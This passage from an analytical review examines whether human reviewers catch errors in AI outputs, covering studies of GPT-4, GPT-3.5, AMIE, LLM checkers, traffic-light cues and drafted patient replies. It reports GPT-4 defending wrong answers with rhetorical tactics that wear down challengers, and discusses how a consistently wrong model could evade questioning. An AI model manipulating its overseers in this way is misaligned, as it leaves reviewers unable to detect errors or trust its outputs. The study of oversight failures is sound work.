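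Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The 72 may be the ones who tried to check GPT-4's answers. Not all of the 4,339 prompts were challenges. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a page by the training company Skills4Good AI and therefore a weak source, reports 132 validation attempts. If that is right, only about 3% of the prompts were challenges, an average of fewer than two for each of the 72 consultants, and many conversations would have been too short to show all three stages of the escalation.

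Coding of this kind can describe GPT-4's replies but can't show that the challenges caused them. Replies may become longer and more insistent as any conversation goes on. Consultants also probably challenged the worst answers most, and those may be the answers that GPT-4 supported with the most rhetoric. A proper test would send the same challenge at random points and compare the replies with those to a neutral follow-up question. It would also have to challenge correct answers, because a model that abandoned every answer when challenged would pass a test with only wrong ones but would be useless to a reviewer who had challenged a correct answer by mistake.

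Applying the labels also requires judgement. When GPT-4 gives more data to support a conclusion, a coder who thinks the conclusion is wrong may label this a tactic, while another coder would label it an explanation. The commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and adds that a business student might defend a recommendation in a similar way. The researchers picked a task they expected GPT-4 to fail, which suggests they had a right answer in mind, but a recommendation about which brand to invest in is easier to dispute than a drug dose. Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023, so the pattern may not hold for later models.

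Counting the tactics in the replies does not measure how often the consultants gave way. Steven Randazzo says that people are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing each consultant's view before the challenge and after the reply, and which view was right.

The study covers only reviewers who check an answer by asking the model that produced it, so it cannot support the broader conclusion of Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, that "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." A clinician who compares a draft with the patient's chart, or a Caddy supervisor who opens the linked guidance, is using a source other than the model's replies. Reviewers who do rely on those replies have good reason to be cautious even if the coding is wrong in places, because a second reply from the same model is not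 independent evidence about the first.

### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

The researchers advise users to check facts outside the chat window. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested checks both inside and outside it. They work on scalable oversight, which studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

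In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, discussed each question with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. They had no other source to consult. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the 75% that participants would have reached by always accepting the model's direct answer.

The model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one question per participant, or 192 times in all, and in 72 of those cases the participant finished with the right answer. That is a hit rate of 37.5%, close to the physicians' one third. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also ended with a wrong answer on about 18% of the 576 questions the model got right. This false-alarm rate amounts to roughly 100 answers, more than the 72 they corrected. In signal detection terms, their d′ was about 0.6, so they could barely tell the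 model's right answers from its wrong ones. The earlier calculation of residual errors assumed that reviewers introduce no new errors, so it would have been far too optimistic for these reviewers.

Even 37.5% overstates what the participants detected. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had given the right answer this time. In 12 others, participants had found no useful information, seemed to have selected the wrong button, already knew the answer or had broken the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it from different angles. Recchia and colleagues warn that such questioning would fail against a model that was wrong but consistent.

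Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy improved no more than the other group's. The finding about wrong answers comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

The second study gave participants much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. For each question, participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning and gave a new estimate. Next, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any other chatbot, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

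The lists did not help: accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More worryingly, after 20 minutes of searching, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, including when it was wrong. One question was which of two Lojban sentences correctly translates a line about crying at a funeral. GPT-4's answer to a question like this contains many small claims about individual words. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any of these claims may have made participants more confident in the final answer, even though the error lay elsewhere.

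This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. These participants did the work of reviewing rather than skimming. A hospital could therefore give its reviewers more time and links to sources, and they might still use both to support the draft.

The evidence for confirmation bias is good but indirect. Some questions may have misled both GPT-4 and anyone who searched the web, in which case confidence would have risen even in participants who had never seen the AI's answer. Ruling this out would require comparing two groups on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, with only one group seeing its answer before searching. Participants also moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research had some value.

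Recchia and colleagues also included ten people who worked without any AI. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study and two others did very badly. This is weak evidence that the AI added nothing. With ten people and such a wide spread, the average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The spread may be more informative than the average. People who had seen GPT-4's answer mostly finished close to its 75%, as one would expect if they largely followed it.

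In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from that experiment and concluded that participants probably gained by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This strategy needs a reviewer who knows things the model doesn't, as is often true of a physician who has treated a patient for years or an adviser who has just spoken to the client. The laypeople answering questions about surgery lacked such knowledge, so their results apply best to an organisation that asks junior staff to check work they could not have done themselves.

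### From the experiments to daily work

Faulty outputs were far more common in these experiments than would be acceptable in a deployed system. They made up 22% of outputs in the physicians' simulation, 25% in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, and 50% for the group given faulty advice in Qazi and colleagues' study. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so the share they caught in these experiments is probably higher than it would be in deployment. The size of the difference is uncertain because participants who see only a few cases have little chance to learn the error rate and may review them as they would in their ordinary work.

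A high error rate also raises estimates of overall harm. The 14-point loss that Qazi and colleagues found comes from a group that received wrong advice in half of the cases. If errors were rarer, the average loss across all cases would be much smaller, even if physicians caught a smaller share of the errors.

Physicians who know that the patient is invented may read less carefully than they would at work, which would make the measured hit rate too low, but knowing that researchers are watching may make participants more careful, which would make it too high. Recchia and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that greater effort would solve the problem. Participants in the later part of their second study earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. But a bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient, and a physician who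 fears harming a child might look for different things from a freelancer who wants to earn more.

Reviewers probably catch more errors in short sessions than they would in regular use. A physician who edits 18 drafts in one session has not spent months reading sound drafts, does not have a full clinic that afternoon, and has not lost skills through disuse. Regular use can also help reviewers, because they can learn which mistakes a particular model tends to make, but only if somebody tells them about the errors they missed. Recchia and colleagues' second study lasted for weeks, but participants had time set aside for each separate task, unlike a physician answering messages between appointments.

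Reviewers of invented cases also lack knowledge they would normally have, such as a physician's memory that the child in the message has a sister with diabetes. This makes the measured share of errors caught too low for clinicians who know their patients, but has little effect for a supervisor who never meets the client. However, experimenters need errors that everyone will agree are errors. Daily work includes doubtful advice and missing context that two experts might judge differently, and reviewers probably catch fewer of these.

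How far the opposing biases offset each other is unknown, so a hit rate of one third could be too high or too low for a particular hospital. In the simulation, 22% of drafts were faulty and physicians missed two thirds of the faults, so about 15% of the replies they sent contained an error. That figure cannot be used to estimate the error rate in replies to real patients, because the researchers decided how many faulty drafts to include.

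## Experiments on changes that help reviewers

An organisation whose reviewers miss most errors can change what the reviewers see, when they see it, or who reviews. Researchers have tested several of these changes in randomised trials, mostly with physicians. A useful change improves reviewers' ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, measured by d′, and does not just make them stricter. Most of the trials report overall accuracy, which both effects can change, so higher accuracy doesn't always mean a higher d′.

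### A traffic light beside the answer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had earlier given faulty ChatGPT suggestions to trained physicians, report a trial of a warning signal in a 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in LLM use worked through six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues.

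ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry of the same title describes the cues. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a coloured light. The colour depended on the average of three models' confidence ratings for the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself). The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it reached that accuracy but not 100%, and green at 100%.

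Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which physicians had seen the cues. According to Syfrah (2026), the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and each plausible alternative earned one, so the score depends heavily on whether the physician reached the right conclusion. The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the light, the benchmark figure or the combination produced the gain.

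The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with faulty recommendations and three with sound ones. If the cues made no difference to the sound cases, physicians gained about 15 points on the faulty ones. If the cues also made physicians doubt sound advice, and so lose d points on those cases, the gain on the faulty ones was 15.2 + d. In a hospital where 2% of recommendations are faulty, the average effect would then be

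0.02 × (15.2 + d) − 0.98 × d = 0.3 − 0.96d.

If the light causes no loss on cases where the advice is sound, the average gain shrinks to 0.3 points because errors are rare. A loss of a third of a point on those cases would cancel the gain. The light could still be worth having if the few errors it prevents are dangerous, but a hospital should find out how often it turns red when the advice is sound.

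The errors in the trial were also easier for the light to flag than errors in real use would be, because the researchers inserted them. A model can often detect a mistake that someone else has put into a sensible answer. In a hospital, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, so GPT-5.1 would be rating mistakes it is prone to make, and the other two models may be prone to them too. If the case description leaves out a drug the patient takes, all three can give high ratings to a recommendation that is wrong for that patient.

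Averaging can also hide useful disagreement. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80% and the three ratings are 100%, 95% and 50%. Their average is 82%, which is above the benchmark, so the light is orange even though one model's rating was only 50%. Since green requires an average of 100%, orange may be so common that physicians stop noticing it.

### Models that check other models

In a more common arrangement, a second model accepts or rejects each output, often after reading an account of how the first model reached its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs as checkers of this kind. The tasks were 19 requests for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Each checker saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation that either met every criterion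 or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, the excerpts always included the one that revealed it.

The researchers varied the account that came with each recommendation, which they call a procedural trace. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and some had a longer account covering every criterion. The most detailed trace also included a claim that one particular criterion had been re-examined, which was false whenever the recommendation violated that criterion. Across 4,551 judgements, the checkers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors at each level of detail, including the one with the false claim.

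The traces did make the models reject more correct recommendations. When the excerpts weren't labeled by restaurant, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one, while d′ barely changed. Qwen3-Next, the most affected, rejected 58% of correct recommendations without a trace and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Anthropic models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next's confidence ratings didn't help identify its false alarms, since they averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

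Adding the restaurant's name to the excerpts is an easy fix for part of this problem, and it cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. With unlabelled excerpts, the checker's stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt was about. Adding the name eliminated that reason. False alarms still rose with longer traces in three of the five models, often because the checker counted a criterion as failed when no review confirmed it. Chen and colleagues suggest giving susceptible checkers a shorter trace or none.

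When faults are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate adds a lot of review work. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts with 200 faults, suppose a checker flags 99% of the faulty drafts, and a person then spends three minutes on each flagged draft and corrects 80% of the faults in them. About 42 faults remain whatever the false-alarm rate, but the workload depends heavily on that rate. The table uses three rates that Chen and colleagues measured: 5% for Google's Gemma model with labelled excerpts and no trace, and the averages of 39% and 60% with unlabelled excerpts.

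| False-alarm rate | Drafts flagged | Share of flagged drafts that are faulty | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 688 | 29% | 34 |
| 39% | 4,020 | 5% | 201 |
| 60% | 6,078 | 3% | 304 |

Reading all 10,000 drafts for a minute each takes 167 hours, and using a checker with a false-alarm rate of 39% would take reviewers even longer. It would still leave far fewer faults than the 133 that remain when people read everything and catch a third. However, the assumption that people correct 80% of the faults is hard to believe in the bottom row, where 97 of every 100 flags are false, because reviewers would soon learn to dismiss the flags.

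The 99% figure is also too high to expect in most real work. A checker can compare a restaurant's price with a review on the screen, but when a draft reply fails to mention a possible blood clot, the checker has to infer the danger from the patient's message. Chen and colleagues leave concealed errors to later research. No people did the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models check better than human reviewers.

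### What an explanation adds

People might catch more errors in an answer when they can see the reasoning behind it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists in the United States diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

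Radiologists who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without an LLM (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than with only a diagnosis from the LLM (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The details only partly support that conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. The extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the bare diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. But on the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with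 a bare diagnosis, and the researchers found no significant effect.

The most important measure for a review step is how often the radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis. With step-by-step reasoning, they did so 30.4% of the time. With a diagnosis and only brief text, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. The reasoning therefore did not make them better at rejecting errors. More likely, they did better with the reasoning because the advice was slightly better and they accepted correct advice more readily.

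The ranked list did worst on this measure. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and when it was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. In three of the seven cases, the correct diagnosis was lower on the list. The result is surprising because physicians use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

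GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so these radiologists would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Recchia and colleagues found the same in their first study of laypeople questioning a chatbot. Published teaching cases are a poor guide to how often a model errs in a busy department, but the result shows that adding an expert reviewer can make final answers worse.

Some explanations help people catch errors, apparently because the explanations are flawed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that, in the same research, explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Software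 that highlights contradictions might therefore be worth testing, though it would not help with answers that are wrong but consistent.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking reviewers to commit to a view before they see the AI's answer should give them something to compare it with. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance, although participants liked them less.

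In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with a classifier, not an LLM. The classifier labelled each of 40 recorded heart sounds "normal" or "abnormal", and the researchers had edited its labels to control how often it was wrong. The paper describes all 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the label before judging each recording, while the other half judged first, then saw the label and could change their answer.

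The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. In the last ten, the display also showed a different recording from the one that was playing, as a sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the label first scored 65%. Every label in that block was wrong, so these figures are also hit rates. There were two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Each group had only 24 people, which makes the 12.5-point gap between them uncertain. A rough 95% range runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The study therefore gives no sign that judging first helps and only weak evidence that it reduces accuracy.

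The study also shows where the method failed. People who judged first were no less accurate without assistance at the end than at the beginning, so they often had the right answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

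A failure this fast and complete is unusual, and an LLM's output gives reviewers more to examine than a single label does. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a customised LLM as either a first or a second opinion on diagnosis. They scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, so this trial also doesn't support having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's opinion. It measured overall performance, not how well clinicians resisted planted errors.

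In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, by contrast, clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis among its top three in 77% of the cases, so these clinicians saw far less wrong advice than those in the later heart-sound blocks.

Judging first is also awkward for written drafts, because a clinician who writes a full reply before opening the draft no longer needs it. The hospital could instead ask the clinician to first write one line about the main danger or the action the patient needs. This would take seconds and might expose the omissions that reviewers tend to miss. Neither of the trials that varied the order tested a step like this.

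### Cardiologists who work from a draft

Another remedy is to give the draft to a specialist who has the original evidence. AMIE is an experimental medical system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one working alone and the other with AMIE's written assessment and a chat window to ask about it. Both could examine the original scans and test data, while AMIE had only text reports.

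For each patient, a specialist in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and called the rest a tie.

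These improvements are sizeable, but the trial compared cardiologists who had a draft with cardiologists who had none. It had no group in which the specialists received AMIE's assessments without a cardiologist's changes, so it can't show how much the cardiologists' review contributed. The specialists also came from the centre where the developers had refined AMIE's instructions, although none of them had worked on the instructions.

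The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in seven of the 107 cases (6.5%). In one case, AMIE described excess muscular ridges in the left ventricle, which the imaging report did not mention. AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologist asked about the ridges, whereas GPT-4 often defended its recommendation in the study of consultants.

O'Sullivan and colleagues write that cardiologists "most often" identify hallucinations. The 6.5% figure isn't evidence of this, because it includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. The specialists found significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments. If the cardiologists corrected all seven hallucinations they reported, they caught roughly between one third (seven of 21, if all 14 errors came from hallucinations they missed) and 100% (if none did). The higher end is more plausible, since cardiologists also made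 many errors without AMIE, but any hallucinations that the specialists also missed would lower the figure.

Omissions raise a similar doubt. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed something in only seven cases, yet the specialists found important content missing from 19 of the assisted assessments. Either the cardiologists overlooked some of AMIE's omissions, or they left out things that AMIE had included.

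AMIE's mistakes also show why the reviewer's access to the record matters. Two tests gave different measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE, which did not have the dates, attributed the difference to an error in one of them. The cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had received treatment between the tests, so both were correct. A reviewer who checked only AMIE's text for consistency would have had no reason to object.

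### Training, disclaimers and seeded errors

The traffic light has the most direct support of the changes tested so far, with a gain of 7.6 points in a single trial where half of the advice was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by a similar amount compared with a diagnosis alone, but it did not make radiologists less likely to follow errors. The AMIE trial is good evidence for giving cardiologists a draft, but much weaker evidence that they can catch its faults. A second model can catch nearly all simple, visible errors, but the same rate can't be assumed for clinical letters. The two trials that compared judging first with seeing the AI's answer first did not support judging first.

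Organisations more often turn to training, disclaimers and seeded errors, which are easier to adopt or to write into a policy. Training has a sensible rationale, and O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend it for clinicians who use AMIE. But everyone in the traffic-light trial had already completed a course, as had everyone in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, so neither study can show what a course achieves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with a diagnostic exercise, and notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. A convincing trial would train a random half of the participants, give everyone the same mixture of sound and faulty drafts, and count both the faulty drafts they caught and the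 sound ones they wrongly flagged.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an online experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images with an LLM's advice. The researchers compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people to rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision. A disclaimer appears beside every answer, so it can make readers warier in general but doesn't show which answers to doubt.

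In *A human in the loop is not a control*, which discusses the heart-sound study, the consultant Neely (2026) advises executives to measure their reviewers with seeded errors. None of these trials tested whether this also improves reviewers' work. Reviewers who learn what they missed might become more careful, or they might only learn to recognise the kind of error the organisation plants. A hospital that already plants errors in its review queue could find out by telling a random half of its clinicians about their misses for three months and then testing everyone with a new kind of error.

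## Records of reviewers at work with deployed systems

Few organisations plant errors in their review queues, but most log how reviewers handle outputs. A log alone can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, but it records ordinary work, which experiments can only simulate.

### Most drafts go unused

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Seven were pilots in live patient records, all using GPT-4 inside Epic's software. Three of these pilots reported how often clinicians clicked "Start with Draft" instead of "Start Blank Reply".

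*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of the AI-drafted replies after five weeks. English and colleagues found 12% use across more than 21,000 drafts. Afshar and colleagues found 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians. Nurses in the pilot by English and colleagues were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool, so the addition of nurses may explain part of the rise.

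An unused draft does not necessarily mean that the clinician overrode it, because they may have phoned the patient, pasted in a standard text or never looked at the draft. When Afshar and colleagues improved the prompt, clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs down but used the drafts no more often, so use probably depends on more than draft quality.

Clinicians who start from a draft usually change it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the need for edits in live pilots as near-universal. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out almost as written. Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent faulty drafts unchanged much more often. However, they had to work from a draft every time, while clinicians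 using a deployed system can ignore drafts they dislike.

The examples from UC San Diego show physicians who kept a draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance, which is good evidence that they thought about the case. An edit count alone would not be good evidence, because a physician can shorten the greeting and leave a wrong dose in place.

### Seconds saved and seconds spent

The time records are less favourable than clinicians' opinions of the drafts. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion improved, but the time spent reading messages, writing replies and completing them did not change. In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies.

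A short calculation helps to explain why drafts save so little time. Suppose a draft adds r seconds of reading to every message, clinicians use a share u of the drafts, and each used draft saves s seconds of writing. The average saving per message is

us − r,

which is positive only if s is greater than r/u. If looking at a draft takes ten seconds and clinicians use 20% of drafts, each used draft must save more than 50 seconds for the hospital to break even. At 12% it must save more than 83 seconds. A hospital could therefore save more time by offering drafts only for the kinds of message where clinicians often use them.

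NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a more positive result, a saving of 7%, or about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft. The notice cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset the gain. If the 7% comes from comparing replies that began from a draft with replies that did not, the difference may be partly because clinicians choose drafts for easier messages.

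Faster replies are also ambiguous evidence of how well clinicians review drafts. A clinician can save 20 seconds because the draft is good or because they did not check it against the chart. Someone has to examine the replies as well as the response times to tell which.

### The Dartmouth analysis

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of messages from a rural health system in the United States. It contains 146,000 patient messages and the replies that clinicians sent between January 2020 and September 2024. The researchers generated AI drafts afterwards and used another model to estimate how much editing the drafts would have needed. No clinician in the study edited an AI draft in the course of care.

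According to Seegmiller and colleagues, the hospital network prohibits the use of their models for live messages. Yet Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that "uses AI to draft responses". In its example, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The release says the portal's AI suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, and a physician "replaced that" by asking whether she might be pregnant. The example probably compares a clinician's reply with an AI draft generated later. If so, it illustrates a serious omission in the draft but does not show a reviewer catching it.

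Most of the 146,000 exchanges served as training data for some of the models. The researchers tested drafts on three much smaller sets.

| Test set | Patient messages | Replies used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 300 exchanges | Real | Sent to patients at the time by 196 clinicians |
| 300 exchanges | Real | Written for the study by four paid clinicians |
| 100 exchanges | Partly synthetic, based on real ones | Written for the study by three clinicians |

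The main result is that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. The 26% figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested on the 100 partly synthetic messages because the researchers did not send real patient data to commercial models. On real messages with replies written for the study, the smaller models that the researchers ran themselves would reduce edits by an average of 9% to 14%, depending on how the researchers had adapted them.

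Even the 26% is a smaller saving than it sounds, because the score counts the sentences a clinician would have to delete from the draft as well as those they would have to add. Suppose a clinician wants to send ten sentences, and the draft has 20, four of which match. The clinician deletes 16 and writes six, which makes 22 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing the whole reply would take 30, so the draft saves eight changes, or 27%. But a clinician who starts from a blank reply has nothing to delete and writes only ten sentences. The draft therefore saves time only if reading it and removing 16 sentences is quicker than writing the four that match. The real replies in the first test set averaged just 55 words, so a draft could save little writing.

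Three clinicians each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. These human drafts reduced the estimated edits by only 24%, about as much as the best models' drafts did. Competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same patient, so a hospital that counts every edit as a corrected error would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

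Seegmiller and colleagues also used a model to sort replies by theme. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, but only 2% of the drafts from models without special prompting or training did. Those drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians. A reviewer of such drafts would often need to replace a confident explanation with a question, which requires noticing that the patient's message leaves out something important.

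Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, estimates in the news release that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. He also suggests that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. Both figures are estimates, and the team has not yet studied how much time clinicians spend editing.

### Fifty discharge notes

A discharge note records why a patient came to the emergency department, what staff did and what should happen next. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at a Seoul hospital of a model that drafts these notes and runs on the hospital's own computers. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases without help. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases. The test used a virtual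 copy of the record system rather than the live one, but the drafts contained the model's real errors rather than ones planted for the test.

The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication. The fabricated passage described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

Five out of six is a high detection rate, but it is based on a single error. Even if the six physicians are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%. They had also written their own notes on the same patient shortly before, which made them unusually likely to notice treatment that never happened. A physician who opens the draft at the end of a shift with 20 patients would remember less.

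For the omissions, Song and colleagues checked whether the notes that physicians had typed without help contained the missing items. They found that 21 of 36 omitted them too, and infer that the items were of little importance. That may be right, but busy physicians can also leave out things that matter. In the other 15 notes, a physician had considered the item worth recording. The audit did not report whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft, which would have shown how well they catch omissions.

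Three other emergency physicians rated the notes without knowing how each had been produced. They scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited versions for completeness and correctness, while editing made the notes more concise. The differences were small (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5 for correctness) and disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first 50 cases. The scores show no sign that editing made the notes more accurate. Such averages are a poor test of review, because removing one invented splint barely affects the mean score of 300 notes.

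### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

Writers who defend human review of AI notes sometimes cite a more impressive figure. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools that turn consultations into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper correctly attributes the errors to speech recognition, but it cites the figure while discussing AI-generated drafts, so readers could easily mistake it for evidence about LLMs.

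The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. It involved no LLM. Software converted the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists corrected it, and the physicians then reviewed and signed the result. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error.

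| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by about half. Hospitals that give an LLM's draft directly to a physician have no equivalent of the transcriptionist, whose whole job was to compare the text with the recording. The physicians' reduction is the closer comparison for those hospitals, but it is still imperfect because these physicians had dictated the notes and knew what they should say.

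Speech recognition also makes different mistakes from LLMs. Some are obvious on the page, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", but others read normally. When one physician dictated a painkiller every four hours as needed, the software dropped "as needed". The sentence still made sense, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician who signed it caught the omission. LLM errors more often read normally, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them.

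### A software company doubles its output

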